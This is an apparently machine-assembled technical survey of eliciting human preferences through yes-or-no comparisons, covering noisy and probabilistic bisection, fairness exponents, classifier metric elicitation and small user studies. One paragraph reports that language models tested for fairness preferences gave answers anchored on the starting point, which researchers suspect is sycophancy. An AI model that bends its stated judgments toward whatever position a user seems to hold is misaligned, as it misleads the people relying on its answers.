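# Learning multi-dimensional human preferences from few yes-or-no answers

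## Bisection in one dimension, with and without wrong answers

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. Economists and market researchers have practised it for decades. Developers of language models now rely on it too. They ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, then train the model towards the kind of answer people pick. Short questions like this are popular because most people can choose between two options, even if few can state how much safety they would give up for a given gain in speed.

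A query, in this report, is a question with two possible answers, so it yields at most one bit of information. A comparison, which shows two options and asks which is better, is one kind of query. A person's preferences may take many more bits to describe. Somebody choosing an AI assistant, for example, may care about helpfulness, safety and cost at the same time. Each of these is a value dimension, d is the number of dimensions, and the task is to learn d unknown numbers from as few answers as possible. For d = 1, a very old method, repeated halving, is about as fast as any method could be. Much of the work on larger d tries to keep that speed, and a good part of the difficulty already appears at d = 1 once some of the answers are wrong.

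### Which side of the peak

In the simplest case, only one quantity can be adjusted, such as the length of an assistant's answers, on a scale from 0 (a single line) to 1 (several pages). A person has a favourite length x* but cannot name it. They can still read an answer of length 0.50 and one of length 0.51 and pick the one they prefer. If they pick 0.51, then x* lies above 0.50, because otherwise the shorter answer would be nearer to x* and they would have picked it.

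This argument assumes that preferences over options on a line are single-peaked, meaning that on each side of the most preferred option, the person prefers whatever is closer to it. Conitzer (2007), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, takes this condition from Duncan Black's 1948 work on voting. The condition doesn't restrict comparisons between options on opposite sides, so a person may tolerate answers that are far too short but detest answers that are slightly too long. Typical examples of single-peaked preferences are those over budgets and over where to put a building along a road.

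Without a single peak, the comparison still gives a direction, but it may not lead to what the person likes most. Someone might like one-line answers, like full essays even more, and find everything in between a waste of time. At 0.3 they prefer the slightly shorter answer, so the search moves toward one-liners and never reaches the essays.

Conitzer works with a finite list of m options in a known order and assumes that a person's preferences have a single peak along it. To find the peak, the procedure compares the two middle options, discards the half on the losing side, and repeats, which takes at most log₂ m comparisons, rounded up. A complete ranking takes at most m − 2 more. For 128 options, that means 7 comparisons for the favourite and 133 for the whole ranking, while a person with arbitrary tastes would have to answer at least 717 to rank them all. Most of this saving comes from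 the single-peak assumption. Conitzer notes that m − 1 extra comparisons, each between neighbours in the inferred ranking, confirm or refute the result, but that is far more than it takes to find the favourite alone.

### Seven answers, and one wrong one

On the continuous scale, the same procedure is ordinary bisection. Suppose the favourite is 0.37. The first query is at 0.5 (in practice, a comparison of two lengths, one just below 0.5 and one just above), and the answer is "lower", so the favourite is between 0 and 0.5. The next answers are "higher" at 0.25, "lower" at 0.375, and "higher" at 0.3125, 0.34375, 0.359375 and 0.3671875. After these seven answers, the remaining interval runs from 0.3672 to 0.375. Each answer halves the interval's width, so it is 2⁻ⁿ after n answers. The width is 0.0156 after six answers and first falls below 0.01 after seven, when it is 0.0078.

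Suppose the person means "lower" on the first question but clicks "higher". Bisection discards everything below 0.5, including the favourite. The remaining answers are truthful and all "lower", so the interval shrinks to 0.5 to 0.5078. The final error is about 0.13, and a thousand more questions would not correct it, because no later query falls in the discarded half. A slip on the seventh question would have caused an error of less than 0.02. Early mistakes therefore cause larger errors than late ones, and bisection cannot detect either.

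This matters even when mistakes are infrequent. If each answer is right 80% of the time, independently, all seven are right in only 21% of searches. One remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Asking five times reduces the error rate per stage from 20% to about 6%, but it takes 35 answers in total, and about a third of searches still contain an error. Asking eleven times, for a total of 77 answers, makes about 92% of searches succeed, but much better methods exist.

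### Why people answer wrongly

The standard account of inconsistent choice is the random utility model. A person attaches some utility u(A) and u(B) to the two options, but at the moment of answering each figure gets a random disturbance from mood, attention or wording, and the person picks whichever total is larger. If the disturbances follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing A takes the logistic form

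P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (u(A) − u(B)))),

where β measures how reliable the person is. When β times the difference in utility is 3, the person picks the better option 95% of the time. At 1.39 they do so 80% of the time, at 0.2 only 55%, and at zero they flip a coin. Statisticians know the formula as the Bradley–Terry model, and people who train language models on human comparisons commonly assume it. A "wrong" answer in this sense is just one that disagrees with the person's own average utility.

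The model's implications for a search depend on the shape of the peak. Suppose liking drops in proportion to the distance from the favourite, like the sides of a tent. Two options a fixed gap h apart then differ in utility by the same amount wherever they lie, as long as both are on the same side of the favourite. Every answer is therefore wrong with the same known probability below one half, which is the constant error rate.

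With a rounded peak, however, answers become less reliable as the search nears the favourite. If utility is −(x − x*)², two options at a distance h/2 on either side of x differ in utility by 2h·|x − x*|. This difference goes to zero as x approaches the favourite x*, so the answers approach coin flips. We call this fading accuracy. A wider gap h makes the difference larger, but the method then relies on the peak being symmetric. If the preference is lopsided, comparing two distant options does not show which side of their midpoint the favourite is on.

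### Probabilistic bisection

If the error rate is constant, the search can handle wrong answers by replacing the interval with a probability distribution. Tsiligkaridis (2015), in *Decentralized Adaptive Search using the Noisy 20 Questions Framework in Time-Varying Networks*, traces this method to Horstein, who devised it in 1963 for sending messages over an unreliable line when the sender can see what arrives. The search keeps a density f over all possible positions of the favourite and queries the median, the point with half of the probability on each side. If answers are right with probability p, it then multiplies the density on the side the answer points to by 2p and the density on the other side by 2(1 − p). Since each side held half of the probability, the total stays at one, and the result is the posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives after the answer. When p = 1, this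 is ordinary bisection.

Suppose p = 0.8. At the start every position is equally likely, so the density is 1 everywhere and the median is 0.5. The first query is at 0.5, and the answer is "higher". The density becomes 1.6 above 0.5 and 0.4 below it, so the upper half now holds 80% of the probability and the lower half 20%. The new median must have 50% of the probability below it. The lower half supplies 20%, and the remaining 30% covers a length of 0.3/1.6 = 0.1875 above 0.5, so the next query is at 0.6875. Ordinary bisection would move further, to 0.75, because it treats the answer as certain.

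Suppose the first answer was the slip from before, with the favourite still at 0.37. The answer at 0.6875 is then "lower", and the median falls to 0.570. Another "lower" there brings it to 0.488. Two truthful answers have moved the median back into the lower half, because the mistake left that half with a fifth of the probability instead of none.

*Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) builds on a theorem by Jedynak and colleagues that when errors are symmetric, querying the median gives the lowest expected entropy after any fixed number of questions. Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. In the step above, the density with heights 0.4 and 1.6 has 0.278 bits less entropy than the flat one, and each later median query at this error rate removes the same amount on average.

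Horstein's analysis was heuristic, and a proof that the search also converges to the right point took much longer. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, credit the exponential rate to their own 2013 paper, which Tsiligkaridis describes as the first rigorous result of its kind for the continuous version. In 2026 a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, *Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence*, presented the rate as a long-standing open question, which is hard to reconcile with that history. The new part seems to be the technique, which tracks the queries as they move from one side of the true point to the other and get closer to it. In practice, the error shrinks by a constant factor per answer, as in noiseless bisection, but more slowly.

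An answer that is wrong with probability q yields at most 1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. This limit is called the capacity of the channel. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) uses it for sorting with faulty comparisons, and *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) uses it to set a target number of questions for locating one of n positions, which is log₂ n divided by the capacity. For q = 0.2 the capacity is 0.278 bits, which equals the drop in entropy above, so probabilistic bisection gets as much information from each answer as the limit allows.

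Certainty costs extra. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound on the expected number of comparisons in a noisy binary search that may fail with probability δ. Up to terms that vanish for large n it is

(1 − δ) · log₂ n / (1 − H(q)) + 2 ln(1/δ) / ((1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

The second term is the number of extra answers needed to be confident in the result. The search needs them only once, at the end, to distinguish the right position from its two neighbours. For 128 positions, a 20% error rate and a 92% chance of success, the formula gives about 29 answers. Majority voting needed 77 because it required high confidence at every stage, including the early ones, where later answers could have corrected mistakes without extra questions.

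The analysis so far treats errors as random. A stricter model allows up to k false answers, placed where they do the most damage. This is the Rényi–Ulam game, or twenty questions with a liar. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) shows that for n equally likely positions, roughly log₂ n + k·log₂ log₂ n questions suffice, and that questions of the form "is it at most c?" do nearly as well as arbitrary ones. For 128 positions, each permitted lie then adds about three questions. That is a small increase, but one has to know k, and a person who errs at a steady rate gives more false answers the longer the questioning goes on.

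### When accuracy fades near the favourite

Assuming a constant error rate is convenient but probably wrong for most human preferences. People are sure that three pages are too many but have no idea whether 140 words are better than 150. If answers become less accurate near the favourite, the update with 2p and 2(1 − p) goes wrong there, because it treats what is nearly a coin flip as an 80% reliable answer.

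Frazier and colleagues repair this by repetition with a flexible stopping rule. At the current median they put the same question again and again, add 1 for every "higher" and subtract 1 for every "lower", and stop as soon as the running total after m answers is at least

√(2m (ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

in either direction, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks. If the answers were pure coin flips, the total would cross this line at some point with probability at most γ. If they lean one way at all, the total drifts in proportion to m while the line grows only a little faster than √m, so sooner or later the total crosses. Statisticians call the probability of detecting a real effect the power of a test, and here it equals one, hence the name power-one test. Whatever the accuracy at that point, the side on which the total crosses is correct with probability at least 1 − γ/2. The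 search can feed that verdict into probabilistic bisection as if it came from someone with a constant error rate.

With γ = 0.2, each verdict is at least 90% reliable, and eight unanimous answers are enough to stop. The average path reaches the stopping line after about 27 answers if the person is right 80% of the time, and after around 1,800 if they are right 55% of the time.

That explosion determines the speed of the whole search. Suppose the advantage over a coin flip is proportional to the distance r from the favourite, as with the rounded peak. Telling the two sides apart then takes on the order of 1/r² answers, so T answers give a precision of about 1/√T. Stochastic approximation, the classic method of Robbins and Monro (1951), achieves this "square-root rate" by nudging the setting after each answer in smaller and smaller steps. Frazier and colleagues prove that their search gets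 arbitrarily close to this rate. For any small positive number a, a suitable average of the query points, with more weight on points where the test ran long, has an error of order at most T^(−1/2+a). They also prove that the medians themselves do not quite reach the square-root rate, and conjecture that the true gap is a factor of ln T. If accuracy stays above one half by a fixed margin, the error still shrinks exponentially in the total number of answers, including repetitions.

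At a constant error rate of 20%, each additional decimal digit of precision takes about 12 more answers, whatever the precision already reached. Under fading accuracy, each additional digit multiplies the total number of answers by a hundred.

Yu, Banerjee and Ritov (2025), in *The Root Finding Problem Revisited*, simplify the method by dropping the belief distribution, and they also sharpen the result. Their search samples at the midpoint of the interval until a power-one test decides, then discards half for good, as in ordinary bisection. The test's threshold rises at each stage, which keeps the total chance of ever discarding the wrong half below a limit set in advance. The final estimate is the point where the search collected the most answers, moved into the current interval if it lies outside. If the signal shrinks in proportion to the distance, the error falls like 1/√T up to logarithmic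 factors. If it shrinks with the cube of the distance, the error falls only like 1/T^(1/6). The method does not require knowing in advance which case applies. Yu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for normally distributed noise, so no other choice of questions would improve the power of T. Stochastic approximation with the usual step sizes does far worse on flat crossings like the cubic one, where its error falls only like a power of 1/ln T.

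When accuracy jumps straight from below to above one half at the favourite, Yu and colleagues guarantee an error of about exp(−c√(T/ln T)) for some constant c. This error shrinks faster than any inverse power of T but more slowly than the plain exponential rate of probabilistic bisection, because the threshold keeps rising, which increases the evidence needed for verdicts that were already reliable.

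The theorems require repeated answers to be independent, but a person asked the same question 1,800 times would soon remember their earlier answers. Fresh examples of the same two lengths would help somewhat. Repetition is not a problem in simulations or with sensors, the settings for which the methods were mostly built. The slow rate matters less than it looks if the aim is to satisfy the person rather than find a precise number. Their answers become hard to interpret near their favourite, where the differences hardly matter to them. With a rounded peak, missing the favourite by r lowers utility by only r², so the loss falls roughly like 1/T.

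### Searching for a single fairness parameter

The unknown number does not have to be a favourite setting. Bisection works for any quantity that splits the possible answers at a threshold, and Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, use it for attitudes to fairness. An outcome causes losses s₁, …, s_g to g groups with known weights w₁, …, w_g. The decision-maker judges the outcome by the power mean of these losses,

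M_p = (w₁s₁^p + … + w_g s_g^p)^(1/p),

and prefers the outcome with the smaller value. Only the exponent p is unknown. At p = 1 the power mean is the weighted average, the utilitarian standard, and as p grows it approaches the largest single loss, so that only the worst-off group counts. The family is less arbitrary than it looks: *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) cites axioms by Cousins that single out exactly the weighted power means. For benefits instead of losses the worst-off group sits at the other end, p = −∞, with the Nash product of benefits at p = 0.

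A comparison of two outcomes then works like a query on a line. Suppose two equally weighted groups each lose 4 under outcome A, while under outcome B one loses 7 and the other loses nothing. B has the lower average loss, 3.5, so a utilitarian (p = 1) prefers it. At p = 2, the power mean is 4.95 for B and 4 for A, so A is preferred. The preference switches at p = 1.24, so the choice between A and B shows whether the exponent is above or below 1.24.

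Raising the exponent from 1 to 2 changes many judgments, but raising it from 1,000 to 2,000 changes almost none, so Becquey and colleagues measure the gap between two exponents by the largest difference they can make to the judged loss of any outcome. They show that if Δ is this gap between the ends of the search range, the number of queries needed for accuracy ε in the worst case is at least log₂(Δ/2ε − 1), suitably rounded, and at most a similar expression with a slightly larger, additive version of the gap. For small ε the two bounds differ only by a constant. With two equal groups, an exponent anywhere from 1 to infinity and ε = 0.0001, both bounds are 12 queries. With very many equal groups, the count grows like log(log(p/q)/ε), where p and q are the ends of the range, so even an enormous range adds very few queries.

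They tried the search on four language models: GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. The models chose between outcomes in scenarios such as disaster relief, at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from their replies. The search needed at most 10 queries on average and never more than 25, but the exponent it found depended on where it started. When it started from p = 1, all four models appeared approximately utilitarian. When it started from p = ∞, with the same scenario, they tended towards protecting the worst-off group. The models also differed from each other, with Llama 4 more egalitarian than Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 in the disaster scenario.

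Becquey and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with whatever position the user appears to hold, and suggest mixing in random dilemmas first to break the anchoring. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that these models had no stable exponent to find. Bisection is fast because it asks no redundant questions, so a single run can't detect contradictory answers. Any ten replies lead to some value of p, even if they follow no principle. The second run, from the other end, exposed the problem, although it would be redundant if the only goal were to minimize queries.

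### From one number to several

With more than one value dimension, the unknown is a preference vector, a list of d numbers. There are two common ways to interpret it. In the first, the numbers are weights. An option with scores a = (a₁, …, a_d) has utility w₁a₁ + … + w_d a_d, so more of each quantity is either always better or always worse. A person prefers a to b when w·(a − b) > 0. This condition divides the space of possible weight vectors along a flat boundary through the origin. Doubling all the weights changes no choice, so only their proportions can be learned, leaving d − 1 free numbers.

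In the second reading, the vector is an ideal point x*, the option the person would like best, and other options are worse the further they lie from it. This suits quantities such as length or formality, because an option can be too long or too formal. The search for a favourite length above was the case d = 1. The person prefers a to b when x* is closer to a, that is, when 2(b − a)·x* < |b|² − |a|². The boundary is again flat, but now lies halfway between the two options. So in both models a noiseless comparison places the preference vector in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, just as an answer in one dimension placed the favourite on one side of a point. The vectors consistent with all answers so far make up the feasible region.

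A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, which sets a minimum on how many answers any method needs. If each of the d coordinates runs from 0 to 1 and is divided into steps of width ε, there are (1/ε)^d cells, and identifying the right one takes d·log₂(1/ε) bits. For five dimensions at precision 0.01, that is 33.2 bits, which takes at least 34 noiseless answers. If 20% of the answers are wrong, each gives at most 0.278 bits, and the minimum rises to about 120. Conitzer uses the same reasoning to show that no method can rank single-peaked preferences much faster than his.

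| Share of wrong answers | Bits per answer, at most | Minimum answers, d = 1 | Minimum answers, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 7 | 34 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 10 | 47 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 13 | 63 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 24 | 120 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 56 | 280 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 229 | 1,144 |

The minimum number of questions grows fivefold when the number of dimensions goes from one to five, but more than thirtyfold when a careful respondent is replaced by one who is wrong 40% of the time. A questionnaire designer will therefore probably gain more from writing clearer questions than from reducing the number of dimensions.

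These figures are lower bounds, and whether a method can get near them depends on who picks the questions. (Questions that come from outside have their own lower bound, which a later section covers.) For a questioner who can invent any options, *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) shows for the weights model that a well-designed question always removes the same amount of entropy from the posterior over the preference vector, whatever the earlier answers were. But when d exceeds one, removing entropy does not guarantee a precise estimate. Halving the interval on a line halves the error, but in five dimensions a search can keep halving the volume of the feasible region while the region stays wide in one direction. The median is also no longer a single obvious point, since many flat boundaries split a region into equal halves. Frazier and colleagues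 left open whether probabilistic bisection can find roots at all in more than one dimension.

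## Finding how a person weighs different kinds of error

A cancer test can miss a patient who has the disease (a false negative) or flag one who is healthy (a false positive). Most doctors would call the false negative worse, but few could say whether it is four times as bad or forty. Anyone who trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, needs this ratio because it determines how suspicious a case must look before the program flags it.

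Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, propose finding the doctor's weighting of errors by showing her the error counts of two classifiers and asking which one she would rather use. They call this metric elicitation, where the metric is the formula that turns error counts into one score. This fits the weights model, with each classifier as an option with known scores and the doctor's weights as the preference vector. With two kinds of error, there is only one ratio to find, so bisection applies almost directly. For more kinds of error, later versions run several one-dimensional searches in turn instead of cutting a many-dimensional region in half.

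### Why there is only one peak

Suppose a share ζ of all patients has cancer. Two numbers then describe a classifier. TP is the share of all patients who have cancer and are flagged, and TN is the share who are healthy and are not flagged. Missed cancers make up a share ζ − TP of all patients, and false alarms make up 1 − ζ − TN. The doctor's score for the classifier is m₁₁·TP + m₀₀·TN, where the weights m₁₁ and m₀₀ are unknown.

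Classifiers can achieve only some pairs (TP, TN), and these pairs form a convex set, meaning that every point on the line segment between two achievable pairs is also achievable. We can combine any two classifiers into a third that tosses a weighted coin for each patient to decide which of the two to apply. Its TP and TN are weighted averages of theirs, and changing the coin's weight gives every point on the segment.

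For given weights, the best classifier is easy to describe. Flagging a patient whose probability of cancer is η earns m₁₁η on average, and leaving the patient alone earns m₀₀(1 − η). The best rule therefore flags everyone whose probability is at least

δ = m₀₀ / (m₁₁ + m₀₀).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold δ is 0.2. In the picture, all pairs with the same score lie on a straight line, and the best classifier is the last point of the set that the line touches as it moves outward. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the probabilities η are spread over the whole range with no gaps or clumps. The boundary then has no flat stretches, and its only corners are the classifiers that flag everybody or nobody. Each ratio of positive weights therefore corresponds to exactly one boundary point between these corners, and vice versa.

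The single peak follows from the same geometry. All classifiers that score above some level lie on one side of a straight line, and a straight line cuts the boundary of a convex set at most twice. Those on the boundary therefore form one unbroken stretch, whereas two separate peaks would need two stretches. Conitzer had to assume single-peaked preferences, but here they follow from the linear score.

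### A search with numbers

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so a single angle θ can represent both, with m₁₁ = cos θ and m₀₀ = sin θ. At 0° only finding cancers counts, and at 90° only leaving healthy patients alone counts. The search runs between 0° and 90°.

Hiranandani and colleagues give a model population in which half of the patients are ill and a single measurement x, evenly spread from −1 to 1, determines the probability of illness as 1/(1 + e^(5x)). Working out the integrals for a threshold δ that isn't extreme gives about −100·ln(1 − δ) − 0.7 misses and −100·ln δ − 0.7 false alarms per thousand patients. Suppose the doctor, without knowing it, weighs a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm. The angle to find is 14.0°. The first round uses five evenly spaced angles:

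| Angle | Threshold δ | Missed | False alarms | Cost to her (4 × missed + false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 22.5° | 0.29 | 34 | 122 | 258 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 69 | 69 | 345 |
| 67.5° | 0.71 | 122 | 34 | 522 |
| 90° | 1 | 500 | 0 | 2,000 |

She makes four comparisons, each between two neighbouring classifiers. She prefers the one at 22.5°, so the search keeps the quarter on either side of it, from 0° to 45°, and divides that range into four again. In the second round she prefers the classifier at 11.25°, which has 17 misses and 179 false alarms, so the range narrows to between 0° and 22.5°.

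The third round comes down to a choice between 11.25° and 16.875°. At 16.875°, the classifier misses 26 patients and raises 145 false alarms. Before rounding, the costs are 248.8 and 248.4, so 16.875° is slightly better. A doctor who uses whole numbers of patients gets 247 and 249 and picks 11.25°. This mistake matters little, because the right answer leaves 11.25° to 22.5°, the wrong one leaves 5.6° to 16.9°, and both intervals contain 14.0°. With the right answer, twelve comparisons have narrowed the ratio to between 2.4 and 5.0.

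Each round halves the interval, so a precision of 0.02 radians, about one degree, takes seven rounds and 28 comparisons. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the count grows like log(1/ε) and that no method can improve on that order. The constant factor can be smaller, however. The two outer comparisons in each round affect which part survives only when answers contradict each other, so 14 comparisons would be enough if the answers are consistent.

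### Wrong answers and too few patients

The guarantee covers a particular kind of error. The doctor may answer wrongly whenever two scores differ by less than some amount ε_Ω, and otherwise she always answers correctly. Each weight is then off by at most

√2·ε + (2/k₀)·√(2k₁ε_Ω),

where k₀ and k₁ bound how densely patients lie around the best threshold. The square root comes from the rounded top of the peak, where the score falls only with the square of the miss, so the doctor can't tell apart a fairly wide range of angles. In the example, every ratio from about 3.4 to 4.7 leads to a classifier that costs her at most one extra false alarm per thousand patients. That is a wide range for the ratio, but a trivial loss for the patients.

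This assumption is more favorable to the search than the previous section's constant error rate, because it rules out wrong answers to easy questions. A wrong answer in the first round can still make the search permanently discard the true angle, as in ordinary bisection.

Real data sets also limit the search's precision, because they allow only finitely many distinct classifiers and so the boundary has steps in it. Hiranandani and colleagues simulated a respondent who never erred, with 28 different weightings. At a tolerance of 0.02 radians, the search failed in 57% of cases on a data set of 19,020 records and in 79% on a breast cancer set of 569, because it got stuck at the nearest classifier that the data allowed. At 0.11 radians, about six degrees, the failure rates fell to 0% and 7%, although with another setting of the underlying model they were 7% and 43%. A small hospital probably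 has too few records to reach the precision that the theory predicts, however carefully the doctor answers.

### One class at a time, or one angle at a time

Diagnosis often involves more than two classes, such as several types of tumour. *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues) gives two methods for this case, one for people who care only how often each class is labelled correctly and one for people who care which class is mistaken for which.

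With k classes, the simpler score is a₁d₁ + … + a_k d_k, where the weights a_i add up to one and d_i is the share of all cases that belong to class i and are labeled i. Each weight is measured relative to a₁. To find the weight of class i, the search uses only classifiers that label every case as either 1 or i. The other classes then contribute zero to every score, and the boundary has the same shape as with two classes. Binary search finds m_i = a₁/(a₁ + a_i), which gives the ratio a_i/a₁ = (1 − m_i)/m_i. After k − 1 searches, dividing all the ratios, including 1 for class 1, by their sum gives the weights. For example, if m₂ = 0.25 and m₃ = 0.5, the ratios are 1, 3 and 1, and the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

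The second method finds a weight for each of the q = k² − k ways of mistaking one class for another. Here the boundary can have flat stretches, so a single weighting may have many best points. Hiranandani and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a sphere inside the achievable set, centred on the classifier that guesses evenly among the classes. On a sphere, the best point for a weight vector lies exactly in the direction of that vector from the centre. The method therefore searches for a direction, which q − 1 angles describe. It finds one angle at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through all the angles repeatedly. Two full cycles were enough at a precision of 0.01.

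The counts are 4(k − 1)⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ for the first method and, with two cycles, 8(q − 1)⌈log₂(π/2ε)⌉ for the second. The half-brackets mean rounding up. For ε = 0.01 this gives:

| Classes | Comparisons, correct labels only | Kinds of confusion | Comparisons, every confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 6 | 320 |
| 4 | 84 | 12 | 704 |
| 10 | 252 | 90 | 5,696 |

Hiranandani and colleagues report the figures for three and four classes from their simulations, and the last row applies the same formulas. (The course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the first column as growing with the square of k, but k − 1 separate searches need only k − 1 times as many comparisons as one.) A person could get through 56 comparisons in one sitting, perhaps 84, but nobody will answer 5,696.

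Errors add up across the searches. In the first method, each weight is off by order ε + √ε_Ω, and the total error, measured as a straight-line distance, grows with √k. In the second method, the total error grows with √q. Wrong answers increase that error more when the sphere is small, because all the classifiers on a small sphere have nearly the same score.

The order notation also doesn't show that errors can be large in practice when the yardstick class has a small weight. Suppose the true weights are 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, and the yardstick is class 1, with weight 0.02. Both searches should find m = 0.039. If one result is 0.005 too low and the other is 0.005 too high, the final weights are 0.02, 0.56 and 0.43, so two equally important classes look quite different. It is safer to use a class that clearly matters as the yardstick.

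On a real data set with 78,823 cases and three classes, the first method recovered 100 random weightings to within 0.12 each, again from a simulated respondent. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called the experiments weak and reasonably asked for a comparison with a simple method that compares random classifiers and keeps the winner each time. With two classes, 20 random comparisons leave the winner about 0.02 from the best threshold on average, by a rough calculation, while 20 comparisons of binary search leave an error of at most 0.016. The gap is much larger in higher dimensions. With three classes and 56 comparisons, the random method would still be off by around 0.07 in the quantities m_i, compared with less than 0.01 for the search.

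### Fairness, curved scores and money

A weighted sum of correct labels does not account for which people the errors affect. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) adds groups of people, so the score can include a penalty for treating the groups differently. The search must find the weights on accuracy, the weights on each gap between groups, and how much accuracy the person would give up for a smaller gap. Penalizing the size of a gap puts a kink in the score where the groups are equal, but the score is linear on either side, so binary search works there. Hiranandani's *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2021) reports that the number of queries grows linearly with the number of unknowns.

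Some people may find the tenth percentage point of disparity much worse than the first. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) handles this with a quadratic score, which is nearly linear among similar classifiers. A linear search among them finds the slope at one place, and slopes at several places reveal the curvature. The number of queries is again proportional to the number of unknown coefficients, which is close to the lower bound, but a quadratic score has many more coefficients than a linear one. With 6 rates there are 27 (6 linear ones and 21 for squares and products), and with 12 there are 90. Hiranandani extends the idea to higher-degree polynomials by approximating each one locally with a polynomial one degree lower.

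The widely used F-measure, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that get flagged, is a ratio of two linear scores. Such ratios still have a single peak, and they take only twice as many queries as a linear score because they require a search for the worst classifier as well as the best.

*Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends the yardstick method to attributes outside the error table, such as price and response time. Each new attribute gets its own search against the accuracy on class 1. At a precision of 0.001, four attributes took 120 queries and six took 200, which fits the same formula as before. The tests used synthetic data, simulated answers, and a known quarter-ellipse trade-off between accuracy and each other attribute. A company choosing among real models would have to estimate that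 curve first.

Bhateja and colleagues also say that their method stops working when more of something is good only up to a point. Their example is the length of a language model's answers, which calls for an ideal point instead of a weight.

### Ten people and a breast cancer data set

The results described so far all come from simulated respondents. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, report what they describe as the first implementation with people. They recruited ten graduates aged 25 to 28. Five knew nothing about machine learning, and five knew nothing about healthcare. On a video call, each participant saw pairs of cancer classifiers, drawn as flow charts and bar charts with results per 100 patients, and clicked on the preferred one. The classifiers were all the same model, fitted to half of a data set of 699 cases, with different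 thresholds. The search used a tolerance of 0.05, which meant five rounds, or 20 comparisons. Participants then compared 15 random pairs without knowing that the search had ended.

For six of the ten people, the elicited weight on a missed cancer was six or seven times the weight on a false alarm. The ratio was near 2 to 1 for two others and 31 to 1 for the remaining two. The weights predicted between 11 and 15 of each person's 15 held-out choices, and 136 of 150 (91%) in total.

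Ali and colleagues admit that they had no baseline, and 50% would be the wrong one. Suppose a participant's best threshold is 0.125 and the random pairs were spread evenly over the range of thresholds. In 77% of pairs, both thresholds would lie above 0.125, so the lower one would always be better for this participant. The crude rule "pick the classifier that flags more patients" would therefore be right at least 77% of the time. The search did better than that for most participants, but by a smaller margin than a reader might expect from the 91% figure.

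The same fact makes the study a weak test of the linear score. When both thresholds lie on the same side of a person's favourite, any single-peaked preference with that favourite predicts the same choice. Only pairs on opposite sides can distinguish a linear score from a curved one. The design also included no repeated pairs, so it is unknown how many of the 14 failed predictions were slips and how many came from a wrong formula.

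The interviews are more persuasive. Every participant knew that missed cancers were worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two classifiers was easier than naming a figure. They also asked for rates as well as counts, and for a description of what each error would mean for a patient. The last request suggests that some of them were still making up their minds as they answered.

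### Can people compare whole classifiers?

Error tables are hard to read, even when the reader doesn't have to decide what she prefers. *MLMC* (2025), which presents a visual tool for comparing classifiers, tested this on a small scale. Six people per question used a shaded spreadsheet of errors to answer questions that had expected answers. On five questions, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 2 of the six gave the expected answer. These tables were larger than the four numbers in the cancer study, so the result doesn't transfer directly to it, but it is relevant to the versions with many classes. The theory allows for wrong answers when two classifiers score almost alike, but someone who misreads a table can also get an easy comparison wrong.

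People also differ in which terms they think the score should include. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) surveyed crowdworkers about a job-matching system and sorted their preferences among seven measures into five clusters. People in two clusters had no particular preference about fairness measures, while the other three clusters differed in which fairness measures people had preferences about. A search that assumes a score without fairness terms would still return weights for people in those three clusters, and its output would not show that the assumption was wrong.

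*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) criticizes the kind of question used in metric elicitation. The paper is about classifiers that may return several labels when they are unsure. It considers showing users pairs of tables constructed for the purpose, as metric elicitation does, which gives the questioner a lot of freedom. But it judges abstract and possibly unrealistic tables "not very operational" and uses predictions on typical groups of cases instead. The multiclass method is especially open to this criticism because, to isolate one ratio, a doctor must choose between two systems that never diagnose most of the diseases she treats.

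But the short searches depend on that freedom, because the questioner must be able to produce a classifier at exactly the angle the binary search needs next. Bhateja and colleagues concede that their algorithm would not apply if they could only ask about existing classifiers.

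## Binary search in many dimensions when the questions come from outside

A company can ask its customers only about products it could sell, and a clinic treats whichever patient comes in next, so neither can construct the exact option that a binary search needs. In *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016) study how much of binary search's speed is still achievable when someone or something else picks the questions.

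In this model, the preference vector w is a fixed set of d weights, with length at most 1. In each round, an outside process supplies an option described by a vector u of d scores. This vector has length 1, so it represents a direction. The option is worth w·u. The algorithm guesses a value x for the option and learns only whether x was too high. The directions may come in the least helpful order possible, even one that depends on the algorithm's earlier guesses.

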